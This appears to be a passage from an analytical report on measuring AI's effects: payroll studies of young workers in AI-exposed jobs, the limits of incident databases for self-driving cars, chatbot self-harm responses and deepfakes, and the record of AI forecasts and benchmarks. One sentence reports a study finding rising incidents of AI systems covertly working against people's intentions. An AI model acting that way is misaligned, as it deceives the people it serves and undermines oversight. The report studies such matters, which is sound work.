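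Productivity, usually measured as output per hour worked, is the clearest example. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year.

Even large gains for some workers can look small in a national figure. Suppose a tenth of workers produce a tenth of all output, and AI makes them 10% more productive over four years. National output per hour then rises by 1%, or about 0.25 percentage points a year. An ordinary change in business conditions could easily hide an effect of that size.

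Economic growth can mislead in the other direction, because building AI infrastructure adds to output whether or not anyone uses it productively. How much it adds depends on where the equipment comes from. Statisticians count investment in GDP and subtract imports, so when a company buys $1 billion of foreign chips, the two entries cancel out and GDP is unchanged.

Labour's share of income is another series to watch, since AI could shift income from workers to the owners of machines and software. The share can fall even while pay rises. If total income grows from 100 to 110 and pay from 60 to 63, labour's share drops from 60% to about 57%, although workers earn 5% more. It could also fall because profits rose for reasons unrelated to automation.

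The FBI's total for reported cybercrime losses has the same problem, since it depends on how many victims file reports as well as on any help AI gives criminals.

### How the Stanford payroll study tries to isolate AI

To attribute a change to AI, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. They can't observe that, so they look for a comparison group that AI has affected less. The best-known attempt, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. The August 2026 update follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month.

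The researchers sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Exposure here means how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to automation by language models, whether or not people in that job use one. The researchers mainly compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The headline figure is the shortfall compared with keeping pace:

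1 − (0.89 / 1.10) ≈ 19%

The 19% is a relative fall. The number of young people in exposed jobs fell by 11%, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

Older workers provide a second comparison. If something unrelated to AI had damaged whole occupations, such as accounting or programming, older workers in them should have suffered too, but experienced workers in exposed jobs did not fall behind. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, since fewer of them were leaving their jobs than before.

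Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use usage records, much as Stein and colleagues recommend. They draw on the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations in which people mostly delegate tasks to Claude (automated use) from those in which people mostly work with it (collaborative use). Employment of the youngest workers was about 10% lower for each additional standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between occupations) of automated use. Collaborative use was not linked to lower employment. This is the study's best evidence that AI contributed to the job losses, since it isn't obvious why interest rates or the pandemic would produce the same pattern.

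### The rival explanations

According to Fortune (2026), critics, including economists at Google, disputed the first version as soon as it appeared in August 2025. US interest rates had begun to rise in March 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work could also make employers less willing to hire beginners.

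The update tests several of these explanations with controls. Controlling for education, for example, means comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates. The table gives the percentage-point gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Differences between occupations taken into account | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
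|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

The estimate changes little with controls for interest rates and remote work, or when technology firms are left out. Controlling for education cuts it by half or more. With all three controls, the gap in either sample is small enough to be due to chance.

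The main dispute is over how to interpret the education result. Graduates may be struggling because the pandemic disrupted their studies, in which case the control removes a false effect. But language models are good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so a job's need for a degree may be part of the reason AI threatens it. In that case the control removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. Payroll data can't settle this, because hardly any jobs combine low AI exposure with a high share of graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range. They also find that exposed young workers fell behind in occupations with few graduates, which suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

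The timing raises another difficulty. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom, and were complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The remaining 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, so they can't be just a return to normal, but they could still continue a decline that began before the release.

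The disagreement about remote work comes at least partly from the data. *The Broken Ladder*, a 2026 paper by Lambert and Schindler, uses online professional profiles and job advertisements, and finds that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens greatly once remote work is taken into account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with payroll records and still found the link. A third explanation is a general hiring freeze, which would hurt young people most because they are the ones looking for a first job. But a freeze does not easily explain why young people in less exposed occupations did so much better.

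### Why other studies find so little

ADP's payroll sample overrepresents large firms and jobs with high AI exposure relative to the US economy. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar comparison using the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. The gap in the payroll data was 13.2 points.

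The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did better than others in the survey. Some of this difference may come from a change in how the Bureau estimates migration, which affected the 2024 survey's weights. Without the weights, the overall gap is 4.7 points, still much smaller than in the payroll data. In a separate Census Bureau study of administrative records, Tucker finds a pattern in the same direction as the payroll study. The direction of the result is therefore better supported than its size, and the evidence does not justify applying the 19% to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

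Most employers report that AI has had no effect on employment. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% said it had no effect, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

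These answers conflict with the payroll study less than they appear to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no sign of widespread job losses. A firm that hires two fewer graduates and two more experienced people can truthfully report no change in total employment. Managers may also not know whether they would have hired more people without AI. The surveys are good evidence against large overall losses so far, but they can't show whether young people are finding it harder to start their careers.

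AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap among young workers, especially since the gap kept widening after interest rates stopped rising. The evidence does not show how large that part is.

### What it costs to wait for results

The payroll findings first appeared 33 months after ChatGPT's release, when the shortfall for young workers in exposed jobs was already 15%. Most sources are slower than payroll records. The latest American Community Survey data available for the August 2026 update were from 2024. A school-leaver choosing a degree or a ministry planning apprenticeships would have had to decide long before this evidence was available.

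Revisions to the study make the series harder to read. Earlier versions reported declines of 13% and then 16%, using a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The current 19% comes from the simpler calculation above. Across the three headline figures, the decline appears to have grown by six points, but on a consistent measure it grew by four, from 15% to 19%. The model's results were also sensitive to corrections in how the researchers matched job titles to occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* continues the series, so users can take all the figures from one version.

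Some effects are simply too small to see in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed jobs. An 11% fall in those jobs therefore removes at most:

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.6% of total employment

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the same period, so an agency that watched only the total would have missed the effect. Finding it required records detailed enough to separate workers by age and occupation, and someone had to suspect beforehand that these were the right groups to compare.

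Better links between usage and outcomes would help. ADP removes firm names from the data, so the researchers can't check whether employers that adopted AI cut junior hiring more than those that didn't. They compared states instead. The fall was steepest in the states with the most Claude use per worker, at about 19% for the most exposed fifth of jobs. Those states may differ from the rest in many other ways. Even with firm names, a similar doubt would remain, because companies that adopt AI early may have been planning to hire differently anyway.

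## Whether incident counts follow actual harm

Official statistics count outcomes without showing which of them involved AI. Incident databases include only events involving AI, but nobody knows how many similar events they miss, or how often people used the same systems without being harmed.

People who use incident counts to track risk accept that the counts are far too low. They argue that a consistent undercount can still show a trend, just as emergency department visits can track suicide attempts although most people who attempt suicide never appear in the hospital data. Critics reply that the undercount isn't consistent, because the share of incidents that becomes public changes from year to year. That share matters as much as the harm itself, since a count is the product of three quantities:

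recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a chatbot three times as much as a year ago, each conversation is half as likely to do harm, and journalists report twice as large a share of the harmful cases. The incident count triples, although the product has become safer. If journalists had kept reporting the same share, the count would have risen by half.

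*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating how far unreported incidents could explain a pattern in the data. This matters for the AI Incident Database, whose annual count rose by 55%, from 233 for 2024 to 362 for 2025. If the database captured the same share of harmful events in both years, the actual number also rose by 55%. But if the share could have been anywhere from 10% to 30% in either year, there were between 780 and 2,330 harmful events in 2024 and between 1,210 and 3,620 in 2025. The actual number could then have fallen by almost half or more than quadrupled.

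Public attention can raise or lower the share of AI failures that get reported. Journalists report more failures when AI is in the news, but may stop covering them once they seem routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes both effects and treats growing underreporting as probably the larger one.

One partial check is to compare how fast incidents and attention grow. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) found that monthly incidents of AI systems covertly working against people's intentions, or behaving in related ways, rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing the subject rose 1.7-fold. Attention alone probably doesn't explain the difference, though heavier use of AI could.

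### The filters between a harm and a database

An event has to pass six filters before it becomes an entry in a public database.

| Filter | What has to happen | Harms that tend to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | Small losses spread over many people |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that an AI system played a part | Rejections by screening software that applicants know nothing about |
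| Recording | Someone writes the case down and keeps the record | Harm in places without investigators or a complaints procedure |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who makes it public | Failures that companies settle privately |
| Capture | A contributor or a search program finds the report | Cases in local media or less common languages |
| Scope | The case fits the database's definition | Gradual changes with no distinct event |

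If a famous chatbot gives an American teenager shocking advice, the case easily passes these filters. The family may have a lawyer, the company is well known and the English-language press will cover the story. But when software at a benefits office in a small country wrongly delays thousands of payments, each claimant may see only an ordinary delay, so the case can fail at the first filter.

The filters' pass rates multiply. If each of the six filters passed half of the cases that reached it, only 1.6% of all cases would enter the database. Raising one filter's pass rate from 50% to 75%, for example by adding a tool that searches foreign newspapers, would increase the count by half even if harm stayed the same.

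This selection also distorts comparisons among companies and among victims. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a collection of failures by AI agents, reports that the collection's largest block of records comes from a single research site. Companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in such a collection, so a careful company can look worse than a secretive one. The paper therefore warns against using its counts to estimate how common failures are or how risky any vendor is.

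Incident counts are especially likely to miss harms that develop slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children and states that its data probably undercount dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems. All the accounts come from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms rather than directly from children.

### The comparison with California's collision reports

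Self-driving cars are a rare case where a count based on news reports can be checked against a mandatory record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report any collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars. McGregor, who started the database, co-wrote the paper.

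The paper gives its comparison period as January 2019 to February 2025 and counts 85 months, but those dates span only 74. Its percentages fit a total of 85 months, so the start date may be wrong.

The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, which means that a straight-line relationship between them accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in either. News of a crash can take time to appear, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series by up to six months in each direction. The strongest correlation was 0.199, with the database two months behind, and it could still be due to chance.

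For a second test, the researchers sorted each month into one of six phases, an idea borrowed from the monitoring of epidemics:

1. No recorded incidents
2. Rare incidents
3. Rapid growth
4. A persistently high level without effective safeguards
5. A persistent but lower level, with safeguards working
6. Rare incidents, with safeguards working

A fixed rule assigned each month a phase separately for each source, based on the level of the count and its recent trend. The phases for the two sources matched in 13 of 85 months (15.3%).

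Some of that agreement would occur by accident. If one source put 20% of months in a phase and the other put 30% there, chance alone would make them coincide on that phase in about 6% of months. Adding up the chances for all the phases gives an expected agreement of 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa shows how much of the possible improvement over chance the sources achieved:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

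A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By this measure, the database and California's records agree on the phase about as often as they would by chance.

Part of the low score was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the first phase. California had at least one collision every month, so none of the 46 could match. The sources agreed in 13 of the remaining 39 months, or a third.

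Differences in scope also weaken the test, because the database's entries are not limited to California or to collisions. The 75 entries in the full study include a dispute over how Tesla had described its driving software and an incident involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. Comparing only Californian collisions would be fairer but would leave even fewer entries.

The clearest mismatch between collision reports and incident counts concerns Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month, and after the suspension it reported almost none. The AI Incident Database lists slightly more incidents for the six months after the suspension than for the six months before. That increase could be due to chance, but the counts did not fall when a large group of cars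 left the road.

Weighting incidents by severity doesn't solve the problem, at least with the existing labels. None of the 75 entries had the highest severity rating, although they included fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. The ratings came from a field on national-security impact, which is a poor measure of physical injury.

California's mileage data show why a denominator is useful and why the right one is hard to find. The database has 39 incidents from December 2020 to November 2024, when companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The raw count was roughly flat over the period, while the rate appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. But chance alone would produce a trend at least this steep about 27% of the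 time. The rate also divides incidents from many places by miles from California alone.

Mandatory reports also have gaps. Lin, Guo and colleagues point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that California has had different reporting rules for testing self-driving cars and for running them commercially, and that companies test on different routes. At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports without adjusting for mileage, and several reports may describe the same crash. A company whose cars transmit detailed data may also learn of more crashes than one whose cars don't.

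A stronger comparison uses crashes per mile driven under similar conditions. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. The study needed mileage data that public incident databases don't have. Because Waymo was involved in the analysis, independent replication would make the result more convincing.

The California comparison is good evidence that a monthly count of news-based incidents can't replace mandatory collision reports. It is weaker evidence about annual counts or other kinds of AI, because it uses few entries, all about one industry.

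### What experts can learn from the entries

Abraham and colleagues still see value in the database. They argue that people who know an industry can read the entries and draw sound conclusions that a formula applied to the counts would not produce.

The researchers first removed incidents involving Teslas, because a human driver was supposed to be supervising the car. Most of the remaining incidents took place in California. The researchers then read the reports for signs that the number of self-driving cars on the road had changed, and picked out three events. Waymo's first recorded collision in the state, in February 2016, marked the start of the risk. A Cruise crash in June 2022 showed that a second company had begun to expand, and a case involving a pedestrian in October 2023 led Cruise to withdraw. According to the paper, this reading identified two of the most important shifts in the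 statistical analysis.

The argument depends on the assumption that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on how far the cars drive. This is plausible, but an analysis based on this assumption can't test whether the cars are getting safer. The paper acknowledges that the method finds changes in deployment rather than in the underlying risk.

It was also a demonstration rather than a blind trial, because the researchers read the entries themselves and had analysed the California data for the same paper. A better test would be to give several independent experts the entries without the collision reports and check whether they identify the same turning points.

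Even so, expert reading can correct obvious errors that a program would make by only counting entries. An expert would know, for example, that the burst of articles about Cruise came from the company taking its cars off the road.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

A more systematic approach is to estimate harm and exposure separately and compare how fast each is growing. It begins with a monitoring question that specifies the group, the exposure, the event and the period, such as "Among driverless cars on US public roads, how many collisions that injure someone occur per million miles driven, in each calendar year?"

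The wording of a question affects how much evidence an analyst can find. A question about 16-year-olds in one state who died after using a particular chatbot might fully match one database entry and partly match dozens of others. Broadening the age group or the location would give a more reliable trend, but for a less specific problem.

The analyst then looks for the best available evidence on harm and on exposure.

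| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A direct count from a reliable source | Mandatory collision reports |
| 2 | A range built from several partial sources | Database entries as the minimum, and a broader official category as the maximum |
| 3 | A range based on expert judgement | A panel's estimate of unreported fraud with cloned voices |
| 4 | No estimate | Experts disagree, or the plausible values differ by more than a factor of 100 |

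The evidence on harm and the evidence on exposure may differ greatly in quality, and the conclusion is only as reliable as the weaker of the two. When harm is estimated as a range, the trend is clear only if both ends move in the same direction. If the minimum rises from 10 to 20 while the maximum falls from 1,000 to 800, harm could have increased or decreased.

Sometimes a monitoring report is right to give no estimate. *AI Hacking Incidents* shows a steep rise in recorded attacks, but nobody knows how many attempts failed or went unnoticed, so the figures can't show whether a typical attempt has become more likely to succeed. A blank entry in the report means that the evidence is inadequate, and a manager would be wrong to take it as a sign that the risk is low.

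If the evidence is good enough, the directions of the two trends give four possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider new restrictions |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Maintain the safeguards and watch the total |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people who remain at risk |
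| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue whatever is working |

Harm per exposure falls whenever exposure grows faster than harm, so a trajectory can be "mitigating" while total harm rises. The trajectories also don't show how large a harm is. A receding harm that still injures 10,000 people a year may deserve more attention than an escalating one that injures ten.

### Chatbots and self-harm

This method is much harder to apply to chatbots and self-harm than to cars. A suitable question would be, "When people in the United States tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, how many responses each calendar year encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it?"

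No agency collects reports of such responses, so tier 1 evidence isn't available. Incident databases provide a minimum, but a very low one, because few people publish these conversations. For the exposure, an analyst could start from OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users. Turning it into a national estimate for two years takes several assumptions:

- The share is the same for every chatbot. In reality, companion apps may attract more people in distress than ChatGPT does.
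- The share did not change between 2024 and 2025, although OpenAI published it only in October 2025.
- Americans are as likely as other users to have such conversations.
- A weekly share of users can be converted into a yearly number of conversations. One person may return every week, or start five conversations in a night.

Estimating the number of harmful responses requires further assumptions, since test results may not match what happens with real users. The following hypothetical figures show how the calculation works.

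| Illustrative estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations involving suicidal thoughts | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The rate of harmful responses falls by 44%, so the trajectory is mitigating, but their number rises by two thirds. A developer that said its chatbot had improved and a crisis service that said more people were receiving dangerous replies could both be telling the truth. Neither figure measures how many people went on to hurt themselves.

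The conclusion is sensitive to the number of relevant conversations in 2024. If there had been 7.2 million instead of 4 million, the rate would have been 0.33 in both years. With any higher number, the rate would have risen and the trajectory would be escalating.

An analyst can express this uncertainty as a probability. Suppose each of the four estimates has a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. The probability that the rate fell is then about 80%. If that range is widened to a factor of three, the probability drops to 70%. Without this probability, the label "mitigating" would make a rough estimate look like a finding.

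An error that affects both years equally distorts the trend less. If the true share of users in distress is 0.30% instead of 0.15%, the number of conversations doubles in both years. As long as the estimates of harmful responses don't change, both rates halve and the trend stays the same. An error in only one year, such as a change in how the company detects distress, can reverse the trend.

The estimate of harm also has to be independent of the estimate of exposure. An analyst might estimate the number of harmful responses by multiplying the number of conversations by a chatbot's failure rate in a test. Dividing that estimate by the number of conversations would return the test's failure rate, which could be mistaken for evidence from real use.

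Victim counts from news reports also need checking. For example, 20 articles might each describe one person's case, and a later feature might discuss all of them and mention OpenAI's estimate of more than a million users a week. If software extracts the number of people from each article, that one feature could raise the total from 20 to over a million. A person should read the entries that contribute most to any total and keep broad estimates separate from identified victims.

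### Deepfakes and the missing denominator

There is no good measure of exposure to deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, videos or recordings that imitate real people. Deepfakes also show how quickly a collection of incidents can turn into a claim about harm. Atherton's roundup, a blog post for the AI Incident Database, stated that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that within four days a Guardian headline was citing the post as a "study" that had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

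Abraham and colleagues tried to get a better measure of risk from 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make or see, so they used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where developers share code, as a substitute. They counted the stars that users had given each program, which work much like bookmarks, and halved the value of a star every 24 months to allow for old software falling out of use. They also included Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of public attention. They then used a statistical model to predict each month's incidents and treated the difference between the actual and predicted numbers as a signal of risk.

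The signal rose in March 2022 and stayed higher, on average, for the remaining 43 months, while the raw count did not surge until 2023. Abraham and colleagues take this as evidence that the risk changed before the count showed it, and they link the change to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion.

The paper gives no release dates, but both programs appear to have come out in 2023, more than a year after the change they are supposed to explain. Their release would fit the surge in the raw count much better.

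The date of the change is also uncertain. With different rates at which stars lose value, the main break came in September 2021 or February 2022. Dividing the series into five periods instead of three moved it to January 2023. All these versions show a higher level in later years, but none dates the change firmly enough to identify a cause.

Dividing by GitHub stars has a large effect on the most recent results. From February to September 2025 the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate of any period in the study. Yet the adjusted signal fell almost to its long-run average, because the programs had gained so many stars. The danger may have stabilised, or stars may have grown faster than the use of deepfakes. Star counts also exclude people who use commercial apps and include people who bookmark a program but never run it.

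Small counts make comparisons unreliable at the other end of the series. The paper compares the three months before a TikTok policy change in August 2020 with the three months after, and credits the change with a statistically significant fall in risk. The database then recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so the comparison probably rests on one or two cases.

Recorded deepfake incidents have clearly become much more common. The method's fourth tier, "no estimate", is the best answer to whether a deepfake is now more likely to harm someone. The paper cautions that its results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk adjusted for exposure.

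### What incident data can support

Incident databases can establish a lower bound on the number of harms, which is often enough for a decision. A bank that finds 15 verified cases of criminals cloning a customer's voice doesn't need the true total to know that voice checks can fail. Because the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms, a lower bound should count only separate events in which someone confirmed both the harm and the AI system's role.

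The databases are also good for discovering new kinds of harm, because a single case can reveal a failure that no test covered. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. Other health services could test for this failure without waiting to learn how common it is. A search that finds no incidents is much less informative, since people may not have noticed or reported the problem.

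How much an entry helps readers understand an incident's causes depends on who investigated it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites several critics who found that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail to help developers avoid the same mistake. The 2018 Uber crash was an exception because official investigators had published detailed reports. Another researcher used those reports to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones.

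Companies seldom respond officially to reported incidents. The AI Incident Database began recording responses from developers and deployers in 2023, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one when Richards and colleagues wrote. They examined 962 incidents, 48 of which had a response, and looked at how companies, victims and lawmakers behaved afterwards. Many incidents involving large technology companies drew few formal responses or none. Deepfake cases, in which the developer and deployer were often unknown, produced the strongest demands for new laws. The sample is biased, but these patterns help show which harms lead to public action.

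Better trend data would have to come from the organisations that run AI systems, because they can count the uses that went well. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends logging near misses, such as an error that a nurse catches before a patient receives the wrong dose. If a hospital's AI system makes 100 dosing errors a year and staff catch 99, a public database will contain at most one incident. If the system improves to 50 errors but tired staff catch only 45, the number of errors that reach patients rises from one to five. The hospital's log would show that the software had improved while the checking had got worse, which can't be worked out from the public count.

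## Whether benchmark scores and forecasts anticipate effects in the world

Organisations follow benchmarks and forecasts hoping to anticipate AI's effects on society. This requires benchmark scores that indicate those effects and forecasts that predict the scores accurately. Forecasters might predict next year's scores well even if the scores are poor indicators of effects on jobs or safety, or the scores might be informative but rise faster than anyone expects.

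### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

AI Digest's annual survey is a good test of forecasters because people made their predictions around the end of 2024 and almost every question had a known answer a year later. Epoch AI helped analyse the results. The 421 respondents came mainly from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

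| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
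| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technological advancement the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards, so the combined forecast was almost exactly right.

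Some respondents seem not to have extrapolated the existing trend in Cybench scores. Others expected companies not to disclose high scores, because these would suggest that their models could help hackers.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined revenue was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

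Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-Bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. Respondents were therefore overconfident about revenue, where they had less data to go on.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge skill, and a company's rating of its own model doesn't measure harm.

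Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. If so, forecasts are least reliable where they would be most useful for monitoring, and better usage records and statistics would make the forecasts more accurate.

### Why most other forecasts were too slow

Other groups have a worse record than AI Digest's respondents. Todd scored several of them in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Advances they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

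Todd also underestimated progress. In August 2025, as a member of the LEAP panel, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. This was higher than most panellists expected, but the best model had reached 40% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right, though, to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

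The most striking forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations.

The earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had similar results. It brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology,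 so general caution about technology doesn't explain their underestimates of AI.

| Forecasters | When they answered | What they predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 421 AI Digest respondents | Around the end of 2024 | Figures for the end of 2025 | Close on some benchmarks, far too low on revenue |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | When AI would solve a major mathematics problem | OpenAI published a solution about 28 years sooner |
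| 169 tournament participants | June to October 2022 | 38 outcomes by mid-2025 | Too slow on AI |
| LEAP panellists | From mid-2025 | Benchmarks and revenue for 2025 and 2026 | Mostly too slow |

These records differ partly because of who took part. AI Digest's respondents had chosen to follow AI closely and expected rapid progress. But within that group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmark questions than people who expected them later.

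How far ahead a forecast looks also matters, because errors in a growth rate compound. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and a forecaster assumes it doubles every six. The forecast is too low by a factor of two after one year and by a factor of eight after three. AI Digest's respondents had to forecast only one year ahead, and the published scores had a recent trend they could extrapolate. The researchers had no comparable series for unsolved mathematics.

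Todd gives two further reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts therefore fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misjudged low scores, which may be about to rise quickly even when they seem stuck near zero. On the logistic curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same improvement would raise a score of 2% to only 4.4%, a score of 10% to 20%, and a score of 40% to 60%.

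The safer way to correct for all this is to look up how the same group did on the same kind of question over a similar period. Moving every published forecast forward a year or two is riskier because forecasters learn from their mistakes. Todd's predictions became more accurate after the end of 2025, and a fixed correction would make such forecasts too aggressive.

### A test built from paid work

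The link between scores and effects should be strongest for tests that resemble real work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, built from 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analysis. Each project has the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and a human professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 28.9 hours and $633.

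An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement shows little when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would still agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex, so more projects will probably need experienced evaluators.

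In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, achieved an automation rate of 2.5%. Many of the agents' failures were crude, such as delivering corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, reported a score of 41.3%.

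Better models explain only part of the rise, because the agents also got more resources. At launch, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* let each agent spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other new models. Agents could work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised drafts before submission. Testing agents with these resources is still a fair way to measure what AI can do at a given date.

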